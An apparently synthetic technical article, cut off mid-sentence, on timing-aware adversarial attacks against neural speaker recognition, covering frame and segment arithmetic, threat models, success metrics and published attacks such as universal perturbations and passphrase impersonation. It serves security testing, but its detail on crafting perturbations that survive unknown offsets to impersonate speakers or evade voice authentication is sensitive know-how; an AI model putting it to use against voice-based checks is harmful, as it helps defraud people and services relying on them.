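# Timing-aware adversarial attacks on speaker recognition and defences against them

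## How a speaker recogniser divides audio into segments

Speaker recognition is the automatic recognition of people by their voices. In speaker verification, a person claims an identity, as when a bank checks callers by voice, and the system accepts or rejects the claim by comparing a new recording with that person's stored voice. In speaker identification, the system searches a set of stored voices for the best match without a claimed identity. Both tasks use a neural network that turns a stretch of speech into a fixed-length vector, called a speaker embedding. Training moves embeddings of the same person's speech closer together and embeddings of different people's speech further apart.

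Before a recording reaches the network, software finds the speech, cuts out a segment and slices it into short frames. The network later pools its results for all the frames into one vector. Each of these steps follows fixed rules about time, which also apply to any disturbance an attacker adds to the audio, because the disturbance is cut up along with the voice. A timing-aware attack is designed to account for these rules.

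### From recording to decision

The x-vector system is a good worked example because most later designs keep its basic structure. Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues describe it in full in *X-Vectors*.

The system slices the waveform into overlapping frames of 25 ms and computes 24 numbers for each, the energies in 24 frequency bands. From each number it subtracts a mean over a sliding window of up to 3 seconds, which removes constant colouring from the microphone or the telephone line. Then comes voice activity detection, the step that separates speech from everything else. In this system a simple energy-based detector marks the frames without speech and the software drops them. (Many other systems run the detector first, on the waveform.)

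The surviving frames enter the network. The first layer combines five neighbouring frames, the second widens the span to nine and the third to 15. Two more layers then process each position separately. With the usual 10 ms between frame starts, 15 frames span 165 ms, about the length of a syllable. The network produces 1,500 numbers for every frame. The pooling layer takes the mean and standard deviation of each of the 1,500 over the whole segment, and another layer compresses the resulting 3,000 values into a 512-value embedding.

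To compare two embeddings, Snyder and colleagues use probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, a statistical model of how much embeddings vary within one speaker and between speakers. Many current systems use plain cosine similarity, as Topbas, Madikeri and colleagues (2026) do in *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness*:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

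The system accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER), the field's standard summary measure, is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. The best x-vector system of Snyder and colleagues reached 4.16% on speech from unconstrained videos and 5.71% on Cantonese telephone calls.

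### The choices that concern time

Almost every step above contains a decision about time, and published systems decide differently.

- The segment may start at the beginning of the file, at a random point, or where the detector finds speech. Gautam (2026), in *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, ran a neural detector, Silero VAD, with a speech threshold of 0.55, a minimum silence of 300 ms and 30 ms of padding around each stretch of speech. All three settings help to fix the edges. So does anything that alters the audio beforehand: the detector found 7,607 utterances in the raw calls, 7,247 after one noise suppressor and 7,971 after another, which had broken long utterances into pieces.
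- Segment length varies a good deal, and often differs between training and use. The x-vector network accepts any length but saw chunks of about 3 s in training. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, train on random crops of 2 to 3 s, move to 6 s in the last stage, and test on random windows of 4 s.
- A recording shorter than the window needs filling up. Borodin and colleagues repeat it, to avoid an artificial tail of silence. A 2 s recording then occurs three times in a 6 s window, and so does anything an attacker has added to it. Padding with silence would leave one copy and 4 s of nothing.
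- Long recordings may yield several segments, with or without overlap. The procedure in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (2017) slides a window of 160 frames along the utterance in steps of half its length.
- Silence may go before framing or after it. In the x-vector system whole frames disappear. The recipe in *An Empirical Study on Text-Independent Speaker Verification based on the GE2E Method* (2020) cuts the silent intervals out of the waveform, joins what remains, and only then computes frames.
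- With several segments, something has to combine them. The 2017 procedure scales each window's embedding to unit length and averages. *Neighborhood Attention Transformer with Progressive Channel Fusion for Speaker Verification* (2024) uses the same kind of average, but only for test utterances over 8 s, which it divides into pieces of 4 to 6 s. *VoxCeleb2* (2018) compares pooling over the whole utterance with two schemes built on ten 3 s crops: averaging the ten embeddings, or averaging all 100 distances between the crops of one recording and those of the other. The gain was marginal.

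The segment length, window length and step together determine how much each frame counts. For example, a segment of 298 frames (3 s of audio) fits two windows of 160 frames with a step of 80, covering frames 0 to 159 and 80 to 239. Frames 80 to 159 count twice, and the last 58 frames fall outside both windows, so the code must either discard or pad them. A disturbance in frames 80 to 159 therefore has double the weight of one near the start, and one in the last 58 frames has none if the code discards them.

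### Counting frames

Let a segment have *L* samples, a frame *W* samples and the hop, the distance between the starts of successive frames, *H* samples. In Kaldi, the toolkit behind the x-vector system, frame *k* starts at sample *kH*, and by default the code keeps only frames that fit completely into the audio. The number of frames is then

$$N = 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{L - W}{H} \right\rfloor .$$

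A three-second segment sampled at 16 kHz has 48,000 samples. A 25 ms frame has 400 samples and a 10 ms hop has 160, so the segment has N = 1 + ⌊47,600 / 160⌋ = 1 + ⌊297.5⌋ = 298 frames. The last frame ends at sample 47,919 (counting from zero), so the final 80 samples are not in any frame.

Other software counts frames differently. *VoxCeleb2* gives 300 frames for the same 3 s. An option in Kaldi also yields 300 by mirroring the audio at both ends, which makes the count depend only on the hop. For one second of audio, the documentation for the speech-data library Lhotse gives 100 frames with mirrored ends. In the PyTorch forum question *Torchaudio*, divinho got 98 frames with the Kaldi default and 101 with a function that centres its frames on multiples of the hop.

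The conventions differ in where they place frames as well as in how many they produce, though a discrepancy of two or three frames probably does not affect accuracy. Under the Kaldi default, frames start at samples 0, 160, 320 and so on. With mirrored ends, Kaldi's code starts frame *k* at 160*k* − 120, so the frames that lie fully inside the audio start at 40, 200, 360 and so on. Frames centred on multiples of 160 instead start at 120, 280, 440 and so on. Two programs that both specify "25 ms frames, 10 ms hop" can therefore compute features from different sets of samples throughout the recording.

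When the segment's start moves by *d* samples, the whole hops in *d* renumber the frames and any remainder changes their content. If the cut comes 160 samples (one hop) later, the old second frame becomes the first, and so on. One old frame drops out at the start, a new one joins at the end, and the other 297 of the 298 frames contain exactly the same samples as before. If the cut comes 80 samples later, no old frame recurs. Each new frame lies midway between two old ones and shares 320 of its 400 samples with each. Even the shared samples get different weights, because the software tapers every frame towards its edges before analysing it. A remainder can never put a frame more than 80 samples, or 5 ms, from the nearest frame of the old grid.

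A difference of 5 ms hardly matters for ordinary speech, because the vocal tract moves slowly. A disturbance that an attacker has optimised sample by sample need not be smooth, so its effect on the features may depend on where the frames fall. How much it depends on them has to be measured experimentally.

Even a shift of exactly one hop has a small effect in the x-vector system, because the sliding mean it subtracts changes a little near the ends. Silence removal on the waveform is a bigger complication. If the detector cuts 80 samples more or fewer from a pause, every frame after the join changes, whereas a system that drops whole frames leaves the content of the remaining frames unchanged. Many networks also reduce the time resolution in their later layers. In the two convolutional networks that Topbas and colleagues trained from scratch, the front ends advance by 10 ms and 20 ms, but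 later layers skip positions, which raises the effective hops to 80 ms and 160 ms. The network in *Study on the temporal pooling used in deep neural networks* (Rouvier, Bousquet and Duret, 2021) reduces 400 input frames to 50 positions, also a factor of eight. In such a network, a 10 ms shift renumbers the input features without changing their values, but it changes the deeper outputs because the layers that skip positions now use different frames. Only a shift by a multiple of 80 ms (1,280 samples) renumbers the deeper outputs without changing their values, and only away from the edges.

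### Why pooling mostly ignores order

Write $h_1, \dots, h_T$ for the vectors that the network puts out for the *T* frames of a segment. Pooling by mean and standard deviation computes, separately for every component,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t , \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(h_t - \mu\right)^2}$$

and passes on the two vectors side by side. Both are sums over frames, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Any rearrangement of the $h_t$ gives the same μ, the same σ and hence the same embedding. Rouvier and colleagues compared several kinds of pooling in one network and got, on a large VoxCeleb1 test list, an EER of 1.45% with the mean alone, 1.29% with the standard deviation alone and 1.25% with both. So the spread of the frame outputs carries at least as much about the speaker as their average does, and a disturbance can act through either.

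A short disturbance can therefore shift the pooled mean by roughly the same amount wherever it falls in the segment. Its influence depends on the share of frames it reaches. For example, half a second of added signal at 16 kHz overlaps 52 or 53 frames, and in a network where each output also depends on the seven frames on either side, it affects 66 or 67 outputs. That is about 22% of the outputs averaged in a 3 s segment of 298 frames, and about 68% in a 1 s segment of 98 frames.

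Although pooling ignores the order of the $h_t$, the order of the input frames still matters, because each $h_t$ depends on a window of neighbouring frames, 15 in the x-vector network. In *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Speaker Recognition Do Not Learn Supra-Segmental Temporal Features*, Neururer, Dellwo and Stadelmann (2023) found that several networks were about as accurate when trained and tested on shuffled frames as on ordered ones, though some lost much accuracy when only the test frames were shuffled.

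The first and last seven frames of a segment lack some of their neighbours, so the software must either produce no outputs for them (298 frames in, 284 out) or fill in the missing context. A segment boundary therefore affects the outputs for about 70 ms inside the segment. In Tushev's (2024) mailing-list thread, *Mismatch between audio duration and number of frames*, the Kaldi developer Daniel Povey says that missing frames are likely due to incomplete frames at the ends of the audio and to models that behave like a convolution without padding. Where the software has removed a pause, the frames on either side become neighbours, and the network uses them as context for each other.

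Attention complicates the picture in two different ways. Attentive pooling replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. In the version that Kang, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Short Segments*, use, a small network computes a weight $\alpha_t$ for every frame from that frame's own content, the weights sum to one, and

$$\mu = \sum_{t} \alpha_t h_t , \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sum_{t} \alpha_t h_t^2 - \mu^2}.$$

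With weighted pooling, reordering the frames still does not change the result, because each frame keeps its weight. But a frame's influence is no longer fixed at 1/*T*, so a disturbance whose frames receive large weights could affect the result far more than its duration suggests.

Self-attention inside the network, by contrast, mixes information between positions before any pooling. In *FineSpeaker* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each position draws on a sliding window of 51 positions of about 20 ms each, or roughly one second of speech. This window is about six times as long as the stretch of speech that shapes a frame's output in the x-vector network, so where a disturbance falls relative to the surrounding speech may matter more.

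### What shorter segments cost

A short segment contains less of the speaker's voice to compete with an attacker's signal, but it also gives the recogniser less speech to work from when there is no attack. Yin and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy for eight models on VoxCeleb1-O, the original test list for a collection of celebrity videos, averaging over 16 short chunks per utterance. The figures are equal error rates (EERs) in per cent.

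| Model | Full utterance | 2 s | 1 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.98 | 2.88 | 7.41 | 18.61 |
| CAM++ | 0.84 | 2.23 | 5.86 | 15.69 |
| ResNet | 1.00 | 3.48 | 7.19 | 16.39 |
| Res2Net | 1.54 | 3.29 | 6.67 | 13.85 |
| ERes2Net | 1.10 | 2.56 | 5.51 | 12.37 |
| ERes2NetV2 | 0.82 | 2.13 | 4.87 | 11.32 |
| ReDimNet-B4 | 0.57 | 1.62 | 4.17 | 11.25 |
| FineSpeaker | 0.67 | 1.73 | 3.84 | 9.12 |

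From 2 s downwards, each halving of the segment length multiplies the error by 2.0 to 2.7. Good results on full utterances do not carry over to short segments. ECAPA-TDNN, a popular successor to the x-vector network with attentive pooling, beats Res2Net on full utterances but does clearly worse at half a second. Small gaps between models are weak evidence, though, because VoxCeleb1-O has only 40 speakers, and Topbas and colleagues found that confidence intervals computed by resampling speakers were about six times as wide as those computed by resampling trials.

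Yin and colleagues also pooled very few frames at a time. Two output positions of FineSpeaker, nominally 40 ms of speech, give an EER of 4.74%, much better than the 9.12% for a half-second chunk. The 40 ms error is lower because the network processed a 3 s segment before its output was cut, so each position had already drawn on a good deal of surrounding speech. In a version without the full training scheme, narrowing the attention window from 51 positions to 25 raised the 40 ms error from 4.93% to 9.94%. A label such as "40 ms resolution" is therefore a poor guide to how much audio can influence a decision, which an attacker or a tester needs to know.

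A model's training matters nearly as much as its design. Kang and colleagues combined ECAPA-TDNN with WavLM, a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech. The last stage of training used 6 s segments, and the model's EER was 2.39% at 3 s, 5.24% at 2 s and 18.44% at 1 s. The 1 s figure is far above the 7.41% in the table for ECAPA-TDNN alone. With a training recipe based on 1 s segments, the same architecture's EER fell to 10.35% at 1 s but rose to 3.17% at 3 s. Their own design, which adds a learned store of typical speaker features, lowered the 1 s EER to 8.33% but was also worse than the baseline at 3 s.

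Borodin and colleagues also warn about comparing results across protocols. The ReDimNet2 network has a published EER of 0.29% on full VoxCeleb1-O utterances, but its public version scored 1.60% on their random 4 s windows. They consider the window a likely cause, though their results do not isolate its effect. After further training on 6 s windows, the same network scored 0.44% on 4 s windows, so lack of speech alone cannot explain the gap.

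Gautam tested speaker recognisers on real customer calls, which are harder than celebrity videos, using segments under one second. The task was to decide whether a voice belonged to the caller or to somebody in the background. Four of five models had EERs between 28.7% and 29.8%, and the fifth was near chance at 47.5%. On live traffic, cropping the detected speech to 700 ms made the competitive models 0.8 to 2.2 points worse than keeping the whole segment of about one second. ECAPA-TDNN performed at chance at either length. This is a preprint by a single author on one company's mostly male, Hindi-speaking callers, so the absolute figures do not transfer to other settings. But CAM++ had an EER of 15.7% on half-second chunks of VoxCeleb1-O and 28.7% on Gautam's benchmark, so channel and task can increase errors as much as short duration does.

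Identification also becomes less accurate when segments are short. In *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments* (2026), the system picked the right pupil for 41% to 55% of utterances under 3 s, depending on the set-up, though the right pupil was among its top five candidates for 72% to 82%. Accuracy improved most between utterances under 1 s and those of 1 to 3 s. Shortening segments as a defence therefore reduces identification accuracy.

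### Perturbations, access and measures of success

An adversarial perturbation is a signal δ that an attacker adds to a recording *x* so that the recogniser decides differently about *x* + δ than about *x*. Usually a bound such as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε keeps it quiet relative to the speech. If *f* is the whole chain from waveform to embedding, *e* the stored embedding of the person under attack and θ the threshold, an attacker who wants to pass as that person looks for a δ with

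$$s\big(f(x+\delta),\, e\big) \ge \theta ,$$

and a speaker who wants to escape recognition looks for one that pushes the score against their own stored embedding below θ. The framing, the detector and the pooling all sit inside *f*. A perturbation optimised for one version of *f* has no guarantee of working on another that cuts the audio elsewhere.

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the score responds to a small change in each audio sample. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) treats this as the most powerful kind of attacker. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit audio and observe scores or decisions, or build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. An attacker with either kind of access may or may not know at which sample the live system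 will start its segment.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the decision the attacker wants. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) warns that methods of calculating it vary. The results can differ widely when timing is involved. If a perturbation works at three of ten possible offsets, an evaluator who counts every placement reports 30%, while one who counts the recording as broken after any success reports 100%. How the audio is delivered matters as much. The 2025 survey of voice authentication describes an attack that succeeded in 98% of digital simulations and in 50% of tests through a loudspeaker and a room.

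Some studies report the EER under attack instead. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) reports an EER of 1.25% for an unprotected ECAPA-TDNN on clean audio. A white-box attack that repeatedly adjusts the audio along the gradient raises it to 12.90% after five steps, 46.40% after 20 and 81.20% after 200. A value above 50% means that impostors now mostly score higher than genuine speakers. The EER assumes a threshold chosen afresh for the attacked scores, whereas a deployed system keeps the threshold its operator set. Measuring how often that system would let attackers in therefore requires the false acceptance rate at the fixed threshold.

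## Stating what the attacker knows and controls about timing

An attack's measured success rate depends on when the perturbation starts and where the recogniser cuts the audio. Testers who do not choose these deliberately usually end up with their script's defaults. The simplest script adds the perturbation from the first sample of a file and passes the whole file to the network, which gives the attacker perfect timing. It is better to write a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, before the first run.

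### Segment offset and speech offset

Suppose the speech in a recording starts at sample *v* and the recogniser starts its segment at sample *c*. The segment offset is *c*, counted from the start of the recording. The speech offset τ is the distance from the start of the speech to the start of the perturbation, and it is negative if the perturbation comes first. Within the segment, the perturbation then starts at sample

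$$v + \tau - c .$$

For example, speech might start 0.8 s into a 16 kHz recording (sample 12,800), and an attacker might mix in a perturbation at that point (τ = 0). If a system starts its segment 30 ms before the detected speech, at sample 12,320, the perturbation begins 480 samples into the segment, which is exactly three 10 ms hops. If another system picks a random window starting at sample 19,280, the perturbation's offset from the start of the segment is −6,480 samples. The segment then misses the first 0.4 s of the perturbation, and because 6,480 samples are 40.5 hops, the frames fall halfway between the positions the attacker may have optimised for.

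Changing the offset *c* moves the cut but keeps the perturbation aligned with the speech, so each stretch of perturbation still lies over the same speech sound. Changing the offset τ shifts the perturbation relative to the speech. A test that varies only one offset therefore shows little about how the other affects the attack.

An attacker who mixes a perturbation into a file sets τ by editing both signals together, but the recogniser still sets *c*. An attacker who plays the perturbation from a loudspeaker beside a person who is talking controls neither, because the attacker does not know when the person will start. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), a study of speech recognition, points out that most attacks that add a signal to speech assume the two are aligned, an assumption that fails for live capture. For attacks that tolerate a delay, such as AdvPulse, it writes the input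 as *x*[*t*] + δ[*t* − τ]. This notation covers only the speech offset τ, so describing an attack on a speaker recogniser that cuts segments also requires *c*.

Attackers may also have some control over *c*. If a voice activity detector chooses the start of the segment, it runs on audio that already contains the perturbation. A sound just before the speech could trigger the detector early, and noise in a pause could stop it from splitting an utterance. A tester should run the detector again on the attacked audio instead of reusing the boundaries from the clean file.

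### Four levels of timing knowledge

Even an attacker with white-box access does not know which window the live system will draw at random on the next attempt. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* sorts attacks by several criteria, including the attacker's knowledge of the model, the delivery channel and how widely one perturbation works, but timing is not one of them. A threat model has to state separately what the attacker knows about timing, and four levels of knowledge cover most cases.

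- The attacker knows nothing about timing, perhaps not even that the system cuts segments, and designs the perturbation for the whole file.
- The attacker knows the segment rule, for instance "4 s from the start of detected speech" or "a random 4 s window".
- The attacker knows the rule and the distribution of its random choices, for instance that every possible starting point is equally likely.
- The attacker knows the actual choice on this attempt and can optimise for that one cut.

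If the rule has no random part, the last three levels are the same for an attacker who submits a file, because running the rule on the file gives *c*. The levels differ in live use, where an attacker beside the speaker may know the rule perfectly and still not know *c*, because it depends on speech that hasn't happened yet.

The difference between knowing the distribution and knowing the actual choice can be put as an inequality. Let *A*(δ, *c*) be the success rate of perturbation δ at segment offset *c*, and let π(*c*) be the probability that the system chooses *c*. Then

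$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{c} \pi(c)\, A(\delta, c) \;\le\; \sum_{c} \pi(c)\, \max_{\delta} A(\delta, c).$$

The left side uses one perturbation for all offsets, while the right side lets the attacker pick a new one for each. The gap between them is what the defender gains by keeping the chosen offset secret, and it is zero if one perturbation is best at every offset. The inequality holds for the best possible perturbations, but real optimisation finds only fairly good ones. If a measured attack does worse when the attacker knows the actual offset than when they know only its distribution, the attack is probably badly tuned.

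### Success at one offset, on average and at the worst

Suppose a tester has *n* recordings, each with its own perturbation and target. Let $S_i(c) = 1$ if the attack on recording *i* produces the decision the attacker wants when the cut falls at *c*, and $S_i(c) = 0$ otherwise. The success rate at one offset, the average over offsets and the rate at the worst offset for the defender are then

$$A(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i(c), \qquad \bar{A} = \sum_{c} \pi(c)\,A(c), \qquad A_{\max} = \max_{c} A(c).$$

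"Worst offset" has a second possible meaning. $A_{\max}$ uses the same offset for all recordings. A tester can also take the worst offset separately for each recording:

$$A_{\text{each}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{c} S_i(c).$$

$A_{\text{each}}$ is never smaller than $A_{\max}$, which is never smaller than $\bar{A}$. Suppose four recordings are tested at four equally likely offsets, and each attack works at exactly one offset, a different one for each recording. Then $\bar{A}$ and $A_{\max}$ are both 25%, because no offset is worse than any other, but $A_{\text{each}}$ is 100%. If all four attacks work at the same offset instead, $\bar{A}$ is still 25% but $A_{\max}$ rises to 100%. The operator could avoid that one bad offset in the second system, but has no such option in the first, and $\bar{A}$ alone would not distinguish the two.

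The relevant figure depends on what the attacker can do. The average applies to an attacker who has one try and cannot influence the cut. $A_{\text{each}}$ applies to one who can steer the cut for each recording, or who can retry many times against fresh random cuts. In the first example, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. If the system always cuts the same file in the same place, resubmitting it does not help. For live playback, the pair (τ, *c*) replaces *c* throughout.

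For all of these figures, the tester should include offsets that are fractions of a hop, because steps of exactly one hop (10 ms) never change the position of the frames relative to the perturbation. Even then, the maximum over the offsets tried is only a lower bound on the true worst case. The tester should also run the same recordings at the same offsets without the perturbation, because some cuts contain little speech and a recogniser may accept an impostor there without any attack.

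Two threat models written out this way might look as follows. The entries are illustrative.

| Item | Perturbation mixed into a file | Perturbation played beside live speech |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pass as one named speaker at the operator's threshold | Stop the system from recognising the person talking |
| Access to the model | Full parameters | Scores only |
| Speech offset | 0 | Anywhere from 1 s before to 1 s after speech starts |
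| Segment rule | Random 4 s window | 4 s from the start of detected speech |
| Timing knowledge | Rule and distribution | Rule |
| Attempts | Five, with a new window each time | One |
| Success reported | Average over windows, and worst window for each recording | Average over both offsets, and worst pair |

### What early attacks assumed

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, attacked an x-vector system that identified 109 speakers. They wanted a universal perturbation, one signal that makes the system name a chosen target whoever is speaking and whatever they say. Utterances vary in length, so they optimised a one-second signal $\Delta$, repeated it, and cropped the result to the length of the utterance:

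$$\delta = \mathrm{Crop}\big([\Delta, \Delta, \dots, \Delta],\, x\big).$$

With full access to the model, the attack succeeded in 99.95% of digital attempts at its loudest setting, where the perturbation's peak was about 19 dB below the speech's peak. At 34 dB below, the average success rate was 83.82%, and the rate against the least vulnerable of the 109 targets was 53.32%.

The formula starts the perturbation at the first sample of the utterance, so the attack works on any speech but has only one alignment. Repeating the perturbation may give the attack some tolerance to a late start. The repetition period of one second is exactly 100 hops of 10 ms, so if the signal starts late by a whole number of hops, every frame after the initial gap contains a piece of perturbation that also occurred in the aligned version, though over different speech. Much of the effect might survive, since pooling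 ignores order. If the signal started half a hop late, no frame would match the original. Xie and colleagues did not test shifted starts, so the effect of either delay is unmeasured.

The room experiment by Xie and colleagues also keeps the speech offset at zero. In a simulated room, their loudest perturbation succeeded in only 1.33% of attempts when training ignored echoes, and in 90.19% when training included simulated echoes from 100 placements of loudspeaker and microphone. But the simulation passes the sum of speech and perturbation through the same room response, as if one loudspeaker played the finished mixture. The scenario they describe, a hidden loudspeaker playing along with a live speaker, would need separate paths and an unknown start time. They report that launching the attack takes 0.015 s, against at least 15 s for a custom-made perturbation (a factor of 1,000, though they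 report 100). A quick launch does not remove the alignment problem, because even a start 15 ms late is one and a half hops off.

In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) trained an attacker to choose when to add noise. The target was a small network that sorts one-second clips into ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop", rather than a speaker recogniser. The attacker hears the command as it is spoken and emits five 10 ms bursts of noise to make the network choose any wrong word. Waiting gives the attacker more information about the speech but leaves less of it to disturb.

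Gong and colleagues first ran a slow search over each whole clip to find good times for the five bursts, using only the target's confidence scores. They then trained a second network to predict those times from the part of the clip heard so far. This network updated its estimate every 10 ms and emitted a burst as soon as the predicted time arrived. It succeeded in up to 43.5% of attempts, compared with 90.5% for the whole-clip search. In one plotted example, it had emitted three of the five bursts before its estimate settled.

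The timing errors suggest that not knowing the future explains only part of the drop. The bursts missed the search's times by 0.1135 s on average, and the network's predictions were still off by 0.1091 s when it had the full clip. Most of the error thus came from the network imitating the search imperfectly, partly because the search itself gave different results on different runs. In terms of the four levels, this attacker knew the actual segment, since every clip lasted one second and the attack started with it, and lacked only the speech still to come. The results are hard to apply to speaker recognition, where pooling should make the exact moment of a burst less important than in a word classifier. They also leave out any distortion from playback through air.

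The attacks in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) needed no timing information about their targets. Feature extraction typically records how strong each frequency is within a short window and drops the phase, or where each wave stands in its cycle. Many different waveforms therefore give nearly the same features, and the attacks used ones that sound like noise to a person. The two speaker recognition services in the study still recognised the original speaker in every case, though each test involved only six people and supplied the audio as files.

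Success here means the system's decision stays the same while human listeners can no longer understand the speech. The attacker also starts with a recording of the victim that the system already accepts. The result is good evidence that details within a window can change a great deal without changing the recogniser's decision, and that an attacker can exploit this without knowing exactly where the windows fall, but it is not evidence that a perturbation meant to change the decision would be equally insensitive to timing.

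### When the speaker must say a set phrase

In text-dependent verification, the speaker says an agreed phrase and the system checks both the voice and the words. A random 4 s window suits free conversation but could cut a passphrase in half, so the system must use a segment that contains the whole phrase. The segment offset then varies only as much as the speech boundaries the detector finds, and an attacker who knows the rule for choosing the segment can predict the offset fairly well.

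*Adversarial Attacks on Text-dependent Speaker Verification System* (Sankala, Parvathala and colleagues, Interspeech 2025) studies an attacker who has ordinary speech from the target but no recording of the target saying the passphrase. The verification system combines the pretrained network WavLM with attentive pooling and compares embeddings by cosine similarity. Its training data covered 1,620 speakers and ten phrases, with each speaker-phrase pair as a separate class, so the embedding reflects both speaker and phrase.

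The attacker collects *M* recordings $y_1, \dots, y_M$ of the target saying other phrases, takes one sentence *x* to disguise, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \max\Big(\theta - s\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(y_i)\big),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

while keeping every sample of δ within a small bound. Each term stops falling once the score against that recording exceeds the threshold by the margin κ. The idea is that audio which matches the target across many phrases will also match the unheard passphrase. Sankala and colleagues tested this on 62 speakers with ten phrases each, making one perturbation for each of the 620 pairs and comparing the result with several genuine recordings of the passphrase.

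| Sentence the attacker disguises | Success rate | Speech above perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Target's own voice, wrong phrase | 64.28% | 30.30 dB |
| Impostor's voice, correct phrase | 60.52% | 35.01 dB |
| Impostor's voice, wrong phrase | 42.12% | 32.37 dB |

The headline figure of 64.28% is for an attacker who already has the right voice and needs only to supply the phrase. The figure drops to 42% for an attacker with neither the right voice nor the right phrase, which is still alarming for a perturbation with less than a thousandth of the speech's power. All three figures assume that the attacker has full access to the model, including its threshold, and delivers the audio digitally.

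The method does not align the attacker's recording with the enrolled one. The two can differ in length and wording, and the system pools each into a single vector before comparing them. The perturbation, however, starts with the attacker's sentence and is specific to it. The survey of threats against voice authentication calls the perturbation "utterance-agnostic", but the published procedure optimises a new one for each sentence. The experiment measures *A*(*c*) only with both offsets at zero, so it does not cover a detector that trims the sentence even a few milliseconds differently.

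The phrase "Okay Google" resisted attack best, while "Birthday parties have cupcakes and ice cream" was highly vulnerable. Sankala and colleagues plan to examine whether the speech sounds in a phrase explain the difference. Length may also explain it, since a longer sentence gives the attacker more samples to alter. A test of shifted cuts would have to separate the effects of length and speech sounds.

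### Replay, synthetic speech and speaking rhythm

A replay attack plays back a recording of the target, and a synthetic speech attack uses software to generate new speech in the target's voice. Neither needs a perturbation, so the attacker has no speech offset to get right, and cutting the segment elsewhere hinders the attacker about as much as it hinders a genuine speaker. Evidence that changing the cut stops adversarial perturbations is therefore no reason to expect it to stop a recording or a cloned voice. If an attacker adds a perturbation to synthetic speech, the perturbation's timing matters again.

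Terminology varies across the literature. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) uses "replay attack" as another name for playing adversarial audio through a loudspeaker, so a reader comparing success rates has to check whether the audio contained an optimised perturbation or just the target's voice.

Sankala and colleagues criticise most earlier attacks on text-independent systems for assuming that the attacker has the target's enrolment recording. An attacker who had it, they argue, could just replay it. This objection is fair for a system that accepts any recording of the right voice, but weaker for one that rejects copies of recordings it has already stored or runs a replay detector. A threat model should specify which of these checks are in place.

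Timing can also identify a speaker, but this is a different subject from timing-aware adversarial attacks. In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi trained a recogniser only on the sequence of speech sounds and their durations. On unaltered audiobook speech, its equal error rate was 24.2% with one utterance on each side of the comparison and 1.8% with eight. When software disguised the voices but kept the durations, the rates were 30.0% and 3.9%. Their attack identifies the speaker behind a disguised voice. It adds nothing to the audio, and the durations it measures are habits of the speaker that do not depend on where a recogniser starts its segment.

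## Testing with perturbations that work at any offset

A recogniser that resists a perturbation optimised for one offset may still be vulnerable to one optimised for a range of offsets. If an existing attack fails when a tester shifts it, that is therefore only weak evidence that the recogniser is robust.

### Why a perturbation fitted to one offset can fail

A late perturbation overlaps different speech, may partly miss the segment, and may be split into frames at different points. Even during a steady vowel, where the speech hardly changes for several frames, a tiny delay can matter because the perturbation and speech waveforms no longer line up.

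Take one frame and one frequency. Let *X* be the Fourier coefficient of the speech, a complex number that gives its strength and phase, and *D* that of the perturbation. Most recognisers compute their features from the power of the sum:

$$|X + D|^2 = |X|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Re}(\overline{X} D) + |D|^2 .$$

The last term depends only on the perturbation's strength, while the middle term also depends on whether the two waves reinforce or cancel. For a perturbation 30 dB below the speech, |*D*| is about 3.2% of |*X*|, so the middle term can change the power by up to 6.3%, while the last term adds only 0.1%. An attacker who knows the alignment can choose phases that give the middle term the desired sign. A delay of half a cycle reverses that sign. At 1 kHz, this is a delay of 0.5 ms, a twentieth of a 10 ms hop.

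A quiet perturbation made for one recording should tolerate a change in the segment offset better than a change in the speech offset, because it stays aligned with the speech when only the segment offset changes. Loudness also helps. At 5 dB below the speech, the last term, which is the perturbation's own power, adds 32% to the speech power, and in a pause nearly all the power comes from the perturbation. An attack for unknown delays therefore has to rely more on loudness and pauses, and probably has to be louder than an aligned one.

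### Averaging the objective over delays

Expectation over transformation replaces the single alignment with an average over many. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it for images, because earlier adversarial images stopped working when the viewpoint changed. The attacker maximises the target class's average log-probability over random transformations of the altered image, such as rotations, rather than its log-probability for that image alone. Each optimisation step samples some transformations and computes the gradient through them.

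Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvPulse*, applied the idea to delays. Their attacker plays a perturbation of about half a second near someone who is talking, without knowing when the person will start or what they will say. For a clip of *L* samples and a perturbation of *K* samples, the objective is

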